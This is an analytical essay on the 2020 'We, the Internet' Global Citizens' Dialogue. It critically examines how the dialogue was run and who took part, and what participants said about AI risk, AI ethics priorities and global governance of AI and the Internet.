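# We, the Internet: what participants said about artificial intelligence and digital governance

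## How the 2020 dialogue worked and what participants were told about AI

We, the Internet is a project that asks ordinary people what they want from the Internet and the rules that govern it. Missions Publiques, a citizen participation agency with offices in Paris, Bonn and Brussels, launched it in 2017 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the annual United Nations meeting that discusses Internet policy but makes no binding decisions. After pilots in 2018 and 2019, the agency coordinated the first full-scale round, the Global Citizens' Dialogue, in autumn 2020, mostly in October. More than 5,000 people in over 70 countries met in small groups. Participedia's *We, the internet* (2020) lists the topics they discussed as their own relationship with the Internet, digital identity, the digital public sphere and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

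We, the Internet's leaflet *Global Citizens' Dialogue* set out a much larger original plan, in which more than 20,000 citizens would meet face to face in over 120 countries on a single day, 10 October 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic made this impossible, so local organisers went ahead when and how they could. The University of Fiji held its dialogue on 3 October, the American organisers held theirs on 24 and 25 October, and a few countries had still not started in early November. The method was fairly uniform despite the different dates, but Missions Publiques' project page, *We, the Internet*, still describes one method on a single day.

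### Who ran it and who paid

Missions Publiques raised the money, designed the debate, trained its partners and analysed the results. In each country a national partner, such as a university, a charity or a local chapter of the Internet Society, recruited the participants and ran the meeting. According to Participedia, which draws on Missions Publiques' results report, an Advisory Board set the main direction, picked the key topics, agreed on the controversies participants should deal with, and supported the process with money and in-kind contributions. Its members included Google, Facebook, Germany's foreign ministry, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), the Council of Europe, the World Economic Forum, the Internet Society and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications was also a global partner, and its representative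 told the IGF in November 2020 that the Swiss government had backed the project since about 2017. *The Pragmatic School of Thought in Open Science*, a paper by McCarthy, Mahony and colleagues, including Missions Publiques staff, adds that these strategic partners also made up the scientific committee.

Google and Facebook, two of the companies whose conduct was under discussion, sat on the board that helped decide what the dialogue would cover. That is a reason to read the briefing material critically, but it isn't evidence that they biased it. The board also included a government ministry, a UN agency and the Wikimedia Foundation, which want different things from the two companies. On AI, UNESCO had a closer tie to the briefing material, since it sat on the board and participants were given its draft policy on AI ethics to read.

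### From video to questionnaire

The Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University, for example, organised the American dialogue as two four-hour meetings on Zoom. CSPO's public invitation, *We the Internet*, describes breakout groups of six to eight people, each with a facilitator. The second day included ninety minutes on AI.

CSPO's *Welcome to the Global Citizens' Dialogue on the future of Internet*, the slide deck for both days, sets out the same four steps for every topic. Participants first watched a short video with basic information and views from around the world. The facilitator then explained the main concepts so that everyone started with roughly the same understanding. The discussion followed and took up most of the time. Finally, each participant filled in a short, anonymous questionnaire. Missions Publiques supplied the videos in local languages,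 with interviews with experts and citizens.

Facilitators were there to keep the discussion going. Prasad, Nisha and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Global Citizens' Dialogue on the Future of the Internet (Fiji)* that facilitators in Fiji were not experts and could not answer questions on the participants' behalf. Organisers there sent participants' answers to a shared web application as the day went on.

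For some tasks, each table gave a joint reply instead of one reply per person. Some percentages in the results therefore refer to individuals and others to groups. In *Internet governance with and for the citizens* (2021), a captioned session transcript from the Internet Governance Forum, Antoine Vergne, who coordinated the project at Missions Publiques, stressed that a figure on disinformation was a percentage of groups. Each group was a table of six to eight people who had reached agreement through discussion.

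Suppose five tables of six people each decide whether a new law is urgent. Three tables vote four to two that it is, and everyone at the other two votes against. The published result is that 60% of groups find the law urgent, although only twelve of the thirty people (40%) do. If the three tables in favour were unanimous and two people at each of the other tables agreed with them, the published result would still be 60%, but the share of people would be twenty-two out of thirty (73%). Table size also distorts the result, since a table of five in Fiji counted as much as an American table of eight. People at a real table also persuade each other or give way to whoever talks most, and the group answer records only where they ended up.

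Participedia, quoting the results report, gives a total of 3,123 group discussions. The same source counts 5,708 individual respondents, who would fill only about 950 tables at six to a table. Each table was presumably counted about three times, once for each joint exercise, so the 3,123 discussions are not independent of each other.

### Who took part

Those 5,708 people did not all answer everything. Individual questions drew between 3,513 and 4,503 answers, or 62% to 79% of respondents. Participedia gives this breakdown of the participants, again from the results report (the last age row is what remains after the published shares):

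| Age | Share | Sex | Share | UN region | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 39.0% | Female | 51.9% | Latin America and Caribbean | 25.1% |
| 25–34 | 26.5% | Male | 46.6% | Africa | 23.4% |
| 35–44 | 14.4% | Neutral | 1.1% | Asia-Pacific | 19.4% |
| 45–54 | 8.9% | Other | 0.4% | Eastern Europe | 16.3% |
| 55 and over, or no answer | 11.2% | | | Western Europe and others | 15.7% |

Other accounts give different totals, mostly because the counts were made at different times and cover different things. Before the IGF met in November, Missions Publiques' *We will be at IGF 2020* (2020) announced 77 countries, the number that also appears on the American slides. At the meeting, in the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020), the organisers spoke of over 70 countries, with some dialogues still to come. They reached "more than 80" by adding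 the stakeholder dialogue, a separate online consultation in June 2020 of people already involved in Internet governance. Later summaries often give the larger number for the citizens' dialogues alone. Last-minute cancellations probably explain some of the remaining difference, since Vergne recalled at least one, in a Nordic country.

Participant counts differ for similar reasons. Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future* reports preliminary results from "over 5,000" participants, 51.2% of them female. According to an invitation by Tazi (2020) in *Internet Governance with and for Citizens*, the agency presented its global results on 14 December. By the final report, the female share was 51.9%. This small shift means that percentages from November and December come from slightly different data.

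None of these totals is specific to the AI sessions, so it would be a mistake to treat 5,708 as the number of people who gave any particular answer about AI. Participedia lists two AI sessions among the day's nine, one on exploring the subject and one on governing it, while the American and Fijian programmes had only one AI session each. Partners could also add their own topics, and 24 did.

The national partners recruited participants using criteria from Missions Publiques (age, gender, education, occupation, place of residence and whether people were online at all). Partners could add other criteria, such as ethnicity or religion, and Missions Publiques reviewed each partner's plan. Most partners combined their own networks and social media with invitation letters sent out at random, and some recruited people on the street. Participedia's fact box lists the method as "random sample", which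 overstates how random the selection was.

Fiji's organisers recruited carefully. They used snowball sampling, in which twenty-five recruiters each invited at least three people from different backgrounds, who were to invite at least three more, and so on. This worked well for reaching Fijians without Internet access, whom an online advertisement would have missed. The organisers received 350 forms and chose 120 people to fit their criteria, of whom 100 attended. But everyone in the pool had applied to attend, and when Prasad and colleagues asked why, 84 of 98 said they wanted to exchange views with fellow citizens. People who don't want to spend a Saturday discussing the Internet with strangers are a large part of any public, and quotas for age and ethnicity do not make up for their absence.

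The number of participants also varied by country. The target was around 100 in each, according to Digital Watch's *Global citizens' debate on the future of internet* (2019). McCarthy, Rowan and colleagues (2023) analysed the Irish dialogue, which had 25 participants, in *The dark side of digitalization and social media platform governance*. The Pakistani dialogue had 200, according to Missions Publiques' *The Global Citizens' Dialogue on Ai & the Metaverse*.

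About half of the dialogues took place online and half face to face, with a few hybrids. The online format excluded some people and made it harder for others to take part. In Brazil, where the whole event was online, a member of the organising team told the IGF that some participants had travelled for hours, a few of them by boat, to a church or public centre with an internet connection. Language also limited who could take part. Participedia notes that organisers in multilingual countries other than Canada often used only the dominant language.

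The participants were young and well educated. Nearly two thirds were under 35, and 38% were students or school pupils. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet governance with and for the Citizens* (2021), Vergne defended the large share of under-25s by pointing to how young the world's population is. The comparison has some merit, but it makes the sample look more typical than it was, because the world's under-25s include small children, who did not take part. The organisers secured at least 600 participants from each UN regional group. This ensured that every region was heard, but it also meant that Asia-Pacific, with more than half of the world's people, supplied a fifth of the participants, while Eastern Europe, with about one person in twenty, supplied a sixth. Worldwide percentages that simply pool everyone are therefore averages for the participants rather than for the world's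 population.

The organisers told the IGF in 2020 that the exercise was "not an opinion poll", because people answered after information and discussion. But their preliminary summary speaks of what "citizens in the world think", and the project page suggests that the results show what the general public will believe in a few years' time. That prediction would require the participants to have resembled the public before the day began, and the public to go through something like the same briefing. The resemblance is doubtful for the reasons above, and nobody has arranged such a briefing for the public. The results do show which concerns and proposals came up among several thousand mostly young, willing people in very different countries after they had heard a short introduction and argued about it.

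### What participants heard about AI

The introduction matters more for AI than for the other topics because most people had less experience of their own to check it against. In its slides for American participants, CSPO defined AI as "a technique that enables computational systems to mimic any type of intelligence", but added that machines can for now solve only specific, very well defined problems. Machine learning, which CSPO called the real subject of the current hype, is the kind of AI that works out its own rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

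The slides showed participants how a model is built and used. People or computers collect data, someone selects and prepares the relevant part, and a learning algorithm searches it for statistical patterns to produce a model. When the model is given new data, it makes a prediction, always based on the patterns in the old data. The examples were speech recognition, personalisation, e-mail filtering, the screening of job applicants and clinical diagnosis.

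Errors can enter at each stage, and the slides listed five:

- biased or incorrect collection of data, or poor records of it
- wrong filtering when someone prepares the data
- mistakes in programming or in the settings of the algorithm
- use of the model in a context that does not suit it
- misreading of the results

Participants also heard about the consequences of AI. If minorities hardly appear in the training data, the model learns that imbalance and its decisions may discriminate. Complex models are hard to understand, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for them. Users may also lose some autonomy. This is a sound account of machine learning in 2020, and a lot of material for ninety minutes.

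Participants were told about AI that sorts, recognises and predicts, but were given no examples of AI that writes essays or makes pictures. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after the dialogue, so participants were not talking about a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

The second half of the material turned to policy, with group work on eleven areas that CSPO presented as UNESCO's recommendations. In condensed form they were:

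1. Diversity and inclusiveness: involve everyone in the design of AI, prevent discrimination and respect local cultural norms.
2. Labour market changes: retrain people of all ages and give workers at risk a fair transition.
3. Social and economic impact: prevent monopolies, assess effects on society and check the quality of training data.
4. Culture and environment: use AI to preserve culture, study its influence on language and reduce its environmental cost.
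5. Ethics education: teach AI ethics in schools and universities.
6. Ethics research: fund it, and build ethical questions into the design of AI research.
7. Ethical use of AI in development: share infrastructure, money, data and expertise between countries.
8. International cooperation on AI ethics: work across borders and apply data and algorithms fairly.
9. Governance mechanisms: make decisions in an inclusive, transparent, multidisciplinary and multilateral way, perhaps under an international legal framework.
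10. Trustworthiness: require AI systems to be transparent and explainable, and develop standards for measuring this.
11. Responsibility, accountability and privacy: settle who answers for an AI decision, redress harm and let people have their data deleted.

The source was still being revised. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an expert group wrote an initial version in the spring, a consultation from June to August brought in more than 50,000 comments, and the revised text of 7 September went to member states. The slides give no version or date for their eleven headings. They told participants that their input would feed into decisions on AI, but by October UNESCO's public consultation was over and the next comments were to come from governments.

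A ninety-minute session on eleven areas left at most about eight minutes for each, before subtracting time for the video, briefing and questionnaire. The wording of the slides also did little to prompt disagreement. The same deck presented competing views of data in the data session, as property, labour, a reflection of the person or infrastructure, but gave only one list of things to promote, address and ensure in the AI session. The slides described this list as "one set of recommendations" but included no alternative set and no drawbacks to any item, so a group that wanted to object had to come up with the objection itself.

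## What participants hoped and feared from AI

At the end of the AI session, participants judged whether AI was an opportunity or a threat. The most common answer was that it is equally both, and around 30% of groups saw more opportunity than threat. These results come from the raw captions of Vergne's Internet Governance Forum session three years later, *Let's design the next Global Dialogue on Ai & Metaverses* (2023). He gave no percentage for "equally" or "more a threat", and he apologised that the numbers on his chart's axis were wrong, so the 30% is approximate. If "equally" was the most common answer, more than about 30% of groups must have chosen it, which leaves less than about 40% for the remaining answers combined.

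It is also unclear whether the 30% counts groups, as Vergne said, or people. In Fiji, Prasad and colleagues report, 55.3% answered "equally", 20.2% saw more opportunity and 18.1% a threat, while "neither" and the last option got about 3.2% each. Fiji had a hundred participants at tables of five, so one table's answer would make up 5% of the total, more than the smallest shares reported. The figures fit 94 individual answers exactly (52, 19, 17, 3 and 3). Either Fiji's organisers collected the answers differently or Vergne was using the word "groups" loosely.

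Participants also answered a very similar question about the advantages and drawbacks of a society that collects and uses more and more data. In the preliminary results from Missions Publiques, 50% called this equally an opportunity and a threat, and 25% saw more opportunity than threat. These percentages measure opinion on data, not AI, though people sometimes quote them as if they were about the digital future in general.

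Participants could answer "equally" because they had weighed better medical diagnosis against lost jobs, or because they had no idea and picked the middle. In Fiji, only six people used the last two options, although some participants told the organisers that AI was new to them, so a number of unsure people probably chose "equally". But 46% of the Fijian participants saw more opportunity than threat in data, so at least some were distinguishing between the subjects.

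Vergne read the global result as a "rather neutral or positive view", which is a little generous. People who think AI is equally an opportunity and a threat do see it as a threat, and without the share who saw mostly threat, we can't tell whether more people saw mostly opportunity or mostly threat. His weaker claim, that people generally didn't see AI as something very bad in itself, is safer.

People also give mixed verdicts on AI in ordinary opinion polls, without a day of discussion. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, from the American think tank Brookings, collects such polls. In one from January 2023, 46% of American respondents expected AI to do equal amounts of harm and good, and in a British one from the same year, 43% saw equal risks and benefits. To show whether the dialogue moved people towards a balanced view or away from it, the organisers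 would have needed to ask the same question before and after. Fiji's organisers did this for the Internet as a whole, and the share answering "equally" barely moved, from 64% to 64.6%, while "more an opportunity" rose from 20.2% to 26.3%. For AI, Prasad and colleagues give only the answers from after the session.

### Hope for science, fear about data

AI includes uses as different as e-mail filters and the screening of job applicants, so the organisers also asked about separate areas. They showed groups pairs of opposing sentences, with a fearful one on the left and a hopeful one on the right, and asked where they stood. Vergne's reason for this design was that policy usually means settling trade-offs, so a dialogue should present people with controversies. The pairs partly made up for the lack of opposing views in the UNESCO list.

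Participants were most hopeful about AI in science and research. According to Vergne, groups saw a lot of opportunity there and little threat. The hopeful sentence was that AI brings many breakthroughs in this area that benefit humanity. The captions garble the other sentence, but its conclusion was that the money should go elsewhere.

But the pessimistic sentence in this pair is about waste, not danger, so a group that worried about AI in weapons research, for example, would have had no reason to choose it. The result shows that participants thought AI research was worth paying for, but not that they thought it was safe.

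Fear was strongest about the use of data. The statement on the left was that people who want profit and power direct how others' data is used, and the one on the right was that data serves humanity and the common good. This pair has the opposite problem, because the fearful statement fairly describes much of the Internet in 2020, while the hopeful one is closer to an aspiration. A group could believe both that companies now use data mainly for profit and that society could one day use it for the common good, but it would still have to choose a single position between the two statements.

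Participants had also discussed personal data at length before the AI session. In Fiji's data session, 75% felt that companies and organisations collect too much of it, and at least 56% did not trust the companies that do so. They may well have carried this distrust into the AI session. I wouldn't dismiss the answer for that reason, since machine learning depends on data, as the briefing had explained. But the fear is at least as much about who holds the data as about what the machines do with it.

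The two results are compatible, because a group can expect AI to help find new medicines and also expect the owners of the data to put their own interests first.

Vergne showed the pairs on a chart and read out no percentages for any of them. Prasad and colleagues do give figures for Fiji, which again fit individual answers better than tables. In condensed form, the positions and their shares were:

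- AI widens economic divides, which can lead to social chaos: 49.5%
- People depend heavily on AI for decisions, so it controls daily life: 41.8%
- People who want profit and power direct the use of data: 39.6%
- Complex AI makes ordinary citizens lose control over their lives: 38.5%
- AI neither adds to suffering and misery nor removes them: 34.4%

These figures come from one country and don't represent the global results. They do show what some of the other pairs were about, and that the order could vary, since Fijians put economic division well above the use of data. The last position is neutral, which suggests that people could place themselves between the two sentences.

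Prasad and colleagues conclude that a large proportion of Fijians saw AI as a threat. Yet none of the four fears accounted for half of the answers, and only 18.1% had called AI a threat when asked about AI as a whole. The two sets of answers are compatible if people can believe that AI will increase inequality and still think it worth having.

### Human rights first, ethics last?

Groups then considered what to prioritize in developing and governing AI. Vergne reported that the highest priority was for AI to be "aligned with human rights". He gave no percentage and did not name the second-highest priority.

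Participants had encountered the idea of human rights earlier in the day, when slides from CSPO presented several views of data. One was that data reflects the person and so should come with basic human rights, and Tazi, who works for Missions Publiques, reported that this view had the most support. Participants therefore favoured human rights in both discussions, although the first may have influenced the second. This preference gives policymakers little guidance, because hardly anyone would argue against human rights and the hard cases are those in which rights conflict, as when a platform uses AI to remove abuse and also deletes legitimate speech.

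In April 2021, Tazi wrote that citizens gave priority to policies on responsibility, accountability and privacy, and ranked ethics last. The phrase "responsibility, accountability and privacy" matches the eleventh UNESCO heading almost exactly, so this is very probably a ranking of the eleven areas on the slides. Tazi gave no percentages and did not say how the other areas ranked.

Even the top and bottom of the ranking are hard to interpret. The top heading ranged from punishment for harm to the sharing of data as a commons, so anyone who cared about one part of it had a reason to choose it. On the American slides it also had its own page, while the other ten headings appeared two to a page. Five of the eleven headings contained the word "ethics" or "ethical", and Tazi did not specify which of them came last. It could have been ethics lessons in schools or an international system for governing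 AI, which would be very different findings.

Tazi concluded that decision-makers should work on concrete options for regulation and not focus on ethics. The call for concrete options is reasonable, but the advice not to focus on ethics is hard to reconcile with participants' answers on whether various organisations should be required to hire ethicists to advise them on major decisions about AI. Vergne said in 2023, again without giving a figure, that participants felt ethics should of course be part of the work in all the different organisations. In Fiji, 58% wanted the requirement for the United Nations, 44% for national governments and 43% for regional international organisations, and few people opposed it for any organisation.

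The likely explanation is that these were different tasks. Participants could say yes to an ethicist at every organisation, but a ranking has to put something last, even if everybody likes it. People may want ethicists in every ministry and still think it more urgent to settle who pays when an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant. Accountability and privacy are also ethical matters, and UNESCO had included both in a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

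Vergne also focused on businesses when he presented the result at the 2021 Internet Governance Forum, describing it as a wish for an ethical point of view inside organisations that build business models on AI. The questionnaire asked about public bodies too, and in Fiji the United Nations got the most support. Requiring organisations to hire advisers is also a modest measure, because the question included no obligation to follow the advice.

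### Did participants know enough to answer?

In its later note on the dialogue, Missions Publiques reports that participants felt they did not know or understand enough about AI to have an informed discussion, and thought companies and governments had the same problem. Participedia lists the lack of background on AI among the dialogue's five main outcomes, and adds that more nuanced topics such as AI drew fewer contributions.

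In Fiji, fewer than 2% of participants said the day's videos and texts were hard to understand, so difficult materials don't explain their doubts. People can follow an explanation of training data and still feel unable to say how a government should regulate it. The long briefing from We, the Internet (2020) may have added to the doubts. Participants who read it learned that AI has no agreed definition, and that people often call a trained model a black box because it can be very complicated to work out what goes on inside.

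Participants' admission that they didn't know enough to discuss the subject could be a reason to discount their other answers. Their views may change once they learn more or hear the question worded differently. On this reading, "equally an opportunity and a threat" mostly means "I can't tell", and the ranking of eleven policy areas after a few minutes on each is close to a first impression. The small number of contributions on AI also supports this reading.

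Missions Publiques attributes two key recommendations on AI to participants. The first is to hold more dialogues on the subject, including more citizens' dialogues. The second is that those who design AI governance should forget no one and should involve citizens. Vergne told the 2021 session that participants across the dialogue were clear that they wanted and needed to be educated, and that they did not think citizens should have to manage this alone.

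There is reason for caution because Missions Publiques organises citizens' dialogues, and it published the recommendation in a note inviting partners to join and raise funds for the next one. Vergne accepted that participants who backed citizens' dialogues in general had been biased by just having been through one. The firmest figures on education come from answers about disinformation, where 69% thought it urgent and useful for public bodies to invest in education, and there is no equivalent figure for AI.

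I think both readings are right, but about different answers. People don't need to understand machine learning to object when a company profits from their data without asking, or to want someone to be answerable for a bad decision. Those answers are about values, and participants gave similar ones in the session on data, a more familiar subject. It takes much more knowledge to predict whether AI will bring scientific breakthroughs, or to decide whether research on AI ethics should come before retraining workers. The participants' own doubts should count against the results on those questions.

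The participants did not believe that companies or governments understood AI well enough to be left in charge of it, which would help to explain why they put accountability first. This is evidence about the participants' trust in these institutions. It doesn't show that AI companies are ignorant, because people who say they know little about AI are not well placed to judge what those companies know.

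### Why a 2025 survey does not give a trend

We can't measure whether such opinions have changed since 2020 by comparing them with the 2025 survey on trust in AI by Carleton University, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (a Canadian think tank known as CIGI) and the polling company Ipsos.

First, the questions are worded differently, and trust and threat are not opposites. Someone can trust a chatbot to summarise a letter and also think that AI threatens their job, or distrust the companies and still see a great opportunity in the technology. Even small differences in wording matter. In another British survey from 2023 that Brookings cites, 58% thought the impact of AI would be neutral, against the 43% who saw equal risks and benefits. That fifteen-point gap probably reflects the wording rather than a change in opinion within the year.

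The people and the procedure differ too. The 2020 participants were mostly young volunteers who had a day of videos and discussion, whereas an Ipsos poll collects individual answers without that preparation. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the two sets of results.

AI had also changed. In 2020, We, the Internet told participants that general AI, a system able to do any intelligent task a human can, was "still more science fiction than reality". By 2025, respondents could have been using chatbots for years. To measure a trend, pollsters have to ask comparable samples the same questions. The American survey that Brookings cites did this, and scepticism about AI rose by eight percentage points between December 2024 and March 2025, while excitement fell by five.

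## Who participants wanted to govern AI and the Internet

The day ended with a session on who should make decisions about the Internet. In the American programme, it followed the AI session and lasted fifty minutes. The organisers asked at which level, from local to global, decisions about AI and several other topics should be made. But their question about who should take part in decisions covered the Internet as a whole, so any statement about whom participants wanted to govern AI is partly an inference.

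Missions Publiques published the preliminary figures below after the 2020 Internet Governance Forum, except for the 50% minimum, which Vergne mentioned at the forum a year later.

| Question | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which topics belong at the global level? | Each topic separately | AI 72%, Internet governance 66%, access 64% |
| Who should take part in decisions? | The future of the Internet | Researchers 79%, civil society 70.1%, no actor below 50% |
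| Who should lead? | The fight against disinformation | Technical community 76.6% |
| Should citizens' dialogues become a normal part of decisions? | The future of the Internet | Yes: 87.1% |

### AI at the global level

The 72% is almost certainly a share of tables, not people. Missions Publiques attributes it to "citizens", but Vergne said in 2021 that participants had rated the levels as groups. The preliminary summary gives no percentages for the other levels, so it is unclear what a table could do if it wanted both national and global rules.

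Participants favoured global governance most for AI, though only by six points over Internet governance, and they also leaned towards it for the environment. They preferred regional, national or local governance for data and disinformation. Vergne attributed their preference on disinformation to people posting in local languages.

The briefing may have widened this difference. The AI policies on the slides that CSPO showed American participants came from UNESCO, a UN agency, and included international cooperation and perhaps an international legal framework. Participants who had just read these had an obvious reason to think of AI as a global matter. In the disinformation session, the examples of what public bodies could do were an EU regulation, a German law on filtering and a Brazilian law on information.

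Governing AI globally and data nationally is also awkward, because participants' greatest fear about AI was the use of data, and a global AI body without authority over data could do little about that. Perhaps people thought of data as their own medical or bank records, and of AI as something from abroad. Concettina Cassa, who moderated the data discussion in Italy, told the Internet Governance Forum in 2020 that participants there, by contrast, wanted legislation to reach beyond national borders and the EU to update its data protection law to deal with AI.

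### Who should take part

Participants chose among actors they had been introduced to earlier in the day. The American slides listed nine under the heading "Who makes the Internet work?": the United Nations, regional international organisations, national governments, local governments, companies, citizens, civil society organisations, the research community and the technical community, meaning the organisations that manage the Internet's core infrastructure. The slides repeated the list at the start of the governance session. The list presented all nine as already helping to make the Internet work, which makes it harder to answer that one of them should have no say.

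According to Vergne, the question was which actors should be part of discussions and decisions on the future of the Internet. Missions Publiques describes the 79% support for researchers as agreement to give them more power in policymaking "over other actors". The answers don't show this, because someone who said yes to both researchers and companies gave neither power over the other.

Missions Publiques ranks the actors in this order: researchers, the technical community, civil society, ordinary citizens, regional organisations, national governments and the private sector. But in the same sentence it reports that civil society followed researchers with 70.1%, so it is not entirely clear who came second. Vergne's 2021 account suggests it was the technical community.

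Companies had the least support and national governments the second least, both behind universities, but at least half of participants supported a role for each. The gap between the most and least supported groups was therefore at most 29 points.

The published ranking omits the United Nations and local governments. If no actor fell below 50% and researchers led with 79%, support for the UN must have been between those figures. A more precise figure would be useful because people often cite the dialogue in support of the UN.

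The organisers described the overall result as support for multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society, researchers, technical bodies and citizens share decisions. This support was fairly easy to give, because participants could endorse every group and did not have to choose who should decide when a government wants to ban something and companies object.

Erlingur Erlingsson of Facebook nevertheless told the 2020 meeting that the results supported including the private sector in the deliberations but not having it lead them. He welcomed this as close to Facebook's approach. The order of the actors in the results is consistent with his reading, but also with a much smaller role for companies, in which they give evidence and others decide.

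The support for researchers probably carries over to AI, since participants doubted that companies and governments understood the technology well enough. I'm less sure that support for the technical community does. The Internet has bodies that look after shared infrastructure for all its users, whereas private companies own much of the computing equipment and many of the models that AI depends on, so no group in AI is an obvious heir to the technical community's good reputation.

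### Leading is different from taking part

The organisers asked who should lead, but only in the fight against disinformation. The technical community came first with 76.6%. Vergne listed civil society, the UN and regional organisations next, without giving percentages, and said national governments had somewhat less support. Citizens did not see themselves as the main actor.

So citizens wanted a say, at least on disinformation, but their support for citizens' dialogues does not mean they wanted to take over from officials. The technical community's first place is more surprising, because organisations that manage core infrastructure do not usually decide which posts people see. Some participants may have taken "technical" to mean technology companies or engineers in general, despite the definition on the slides.

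Trust is a third matter, and summaries often make claims about it when participants weren't asked about it. Tazi wrote in 2021 that because participants firmly favoured global decision-making, "they trust the United Nations" and other international organisations to make decisions, while national governments should be less involved. This infers trust from an answer about the level at which decisions should be made. People can have a low opinion of the UN and still want it involved because it is the only place where nearly every government meets. They can also trust researchers to tell the truth about AI without wanting them to write the law.

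### Global discussion or a UN regulator?

Participants who chose the global level said where decisions should be made, but not who should make them or with what powers. They could have had in mind a treaty, a UN agency, common technical standards or more meetings like the IGF. Vergne described the result in 2020 as strong support for a global discussion on AI. A year later he called the IGF a very relevant place to take decisions, although the IGF does not make binding decisions.

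The answers could still support a case for a global regulator. Participants put responsibility, accountability and privacy first among the UNESCO policies, and that heading included punishment for harm. One way to govern AI globally and punish those who cause harm would be to create a global body with enforcement powers. Another would be for countries to agree on common rules and enforce them in their own courts, which is how a lot of international law works.

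The answers about who should be involved also fit badly with a UN regulator that decides alone. Participants wanted everyone involved, and national governments ranked near the bottom. The UN is an organisation of governments, so putting it in charge of AI would give more power to actors participants were relatively lukewarm about. Tazi saw in the results a will to go beyond national interests, which a UN agency would not obviously achieve.

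In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 70% of people considered AI regulation necessary. This is much firmer evidence of demand for rules than anything in the 2020 dialogue, but like the dialogue, it doesn't settle who should make them.

### The demand for permanent dialogues

The largest majority in the governance session, 87.1%, wanted citizens' dialogues to become a normal part of decisions. This result is also the easiest to discount, because the session was called "Internet for and with the citizens" and Vergne accepted that having just taken part in a dialogue biased participants' answers. He still saw a clear message that citizens wanted to be engaged.

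I would treat the figure mainly as participants' judgment of the day. That judgment was favorable, since people who found the discussion pointless would be unlikely to recommend making it permanent. The figure gives little idea of how many people who didn't attend would agree. The question also didn't define "part of the normal way" of deciding, which could include a dialogue that officials may ignore as well as one they must answer.

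Missions Publiques reports that all the panellists at the 2020 Internet Governance Forum, including those from Google and Facebook, supported making the dialogues a normal part of decision-making. The panel was friendly to the project. Google and Facebook sat on the project's Advisory Board, and the forum's programme lists the German and Swiss governments and the European Commission as co-organisers of the session.

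Vint Cerf, a vice-president of Google and one of the Internet's pioneers, said that informing the public was as valuable as collecting its views, but he was more guarded about answers that affected Google's business. In the data session, 58% of participants wanted to make all decisions about their data themselves. Cerf reasonably objected that services need some personal information and that people "would probably go crazy" if they had to approve every use of it. He suggested that they set general preferences in advance.

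Livia Walpen of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications made the most concrete proposal. Because nobody could organise a worldwide dialogue every year, she suggested that citizens from different countries in every region take part in annual dialogues on the IGF's main themes, perhaps as a permanent feature of the forum. She did not propose requiring governments to act on what the citizens said.

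### What happened to the results

The UN Secretary-General published the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020, before the citizens met that autumn, so it can't have incorporated their results. Missions Publiques nevertheless says, in its 2023 note on a follow-up, that the Secretary-General's office incorporated the results of the 2020 dialogue into the Roadmap. In November 2020, Walpen said that the results were in line with the Roadmap, which is much more plausible.

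The separate stakeholder dialogue may be the source of the confusion. About 300 people from the public and private sectors took part, according to Tazi, and the online meetings were in June 2020, so their results had little or no time to shape the Roadmap. The organisers had designed the dialogue to discuss recommendations from the report of the UN's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation, so the report must have come first, although Missions Publiques says on its project page that the stakeholder dialogues fed into it.

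A more credible route was through Germany and the United Arab Emirates, which were gathering ideas for the Secretary-General on how countries should cooperate on digital matters. Vergne said the stakeholders had assessed three models as part of this work. At the 2020 IGF, he showed the headings of the resulting options paper beside those of the stakeholders' recommendations and asked the audience to guess which was which.

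The game showed that the two documents were similar. This does not prove that the stakeholders influenced the paper, because both documents dealt with the same proposals from the High-Level Panel and were likely to be somewhat similar anyway. Even if the stakeholders did influence the paper, they were specialists, so their influence would not show that the UN had listened to ordinary citizens.

It is unclear whether UNESCO used the answers on AI, although the American slides stated that participants' input would feed into decisions. The 2023 note describes the project's successes in some detail. In Namibia, a minister publicly promised to consider the results, in Pakistan a minister attended and backed a larger participatory process, and Missions Publiques credits the project with a role in Rwanda's AI policy. The note doesn't mention any change by UNESCO. Missions Publiques had good reason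 to include one in a note meant to attract partners, so a visible effect is unlikely.

The results reached other officials. Participedia reports that the German government and the European Commission received a presentation in late 2021. At the 2020 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), Simon Kreye of the German foreign ministry had promised to use the findings in European debates, but he was speaking about disinformation, not AI. The Russian organiser told the 2021 IGF that he had presented his country's results at a discussion with members of parliament in Moscow. Presentations like these are evidence of access to decision-makers, but showing influence would require identifying a decision that the results changed.

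### The planned second round

Vergne hoped that citizens' dialogues would become a normal part of Internet governance by 2026. The 2023 note set out plans for pilots in five countries in October 2023, then a dialogue on AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) in about 70 countries in June 2024. Missions Publiques wanted to link the dialogue to the UN's Summit of the Future, which was due to agree on principles for the digital future, including the regulation of AI.

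It is unclear whether the 2024 dialogue took place. Davies, writing in 2026 for people who wanted more public participation at the UN, cites We, the Internet as a precedent and dates it to 2021, though a 2024 dialogue on AI in 70 countries would have been a newer and better example. Davies also mentions a separate coalition that was still planning a citizens' dialogue on AI in more than 100 countries. This is weak evidence that the 2024 dialogue did not happen at the intended scale.

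The delay matters because the organisers predicted in the We, the Internet leaflet that participants' opinions would remain relevant for only two to four years. By that estimate, the 2020 answers were out of date by the end of 2024.

### Citizens at the UN in 2026

On 6 and 7 July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) describes it as the platform where governments and "relevant stakeholders" discuss international cooperation and share good practice. Most tables in 2020 seem to have wanted a global forum like this for AI, although nothing indicates that their answers led to it. Like the IGF, it is for discussion and has no power to regulate.

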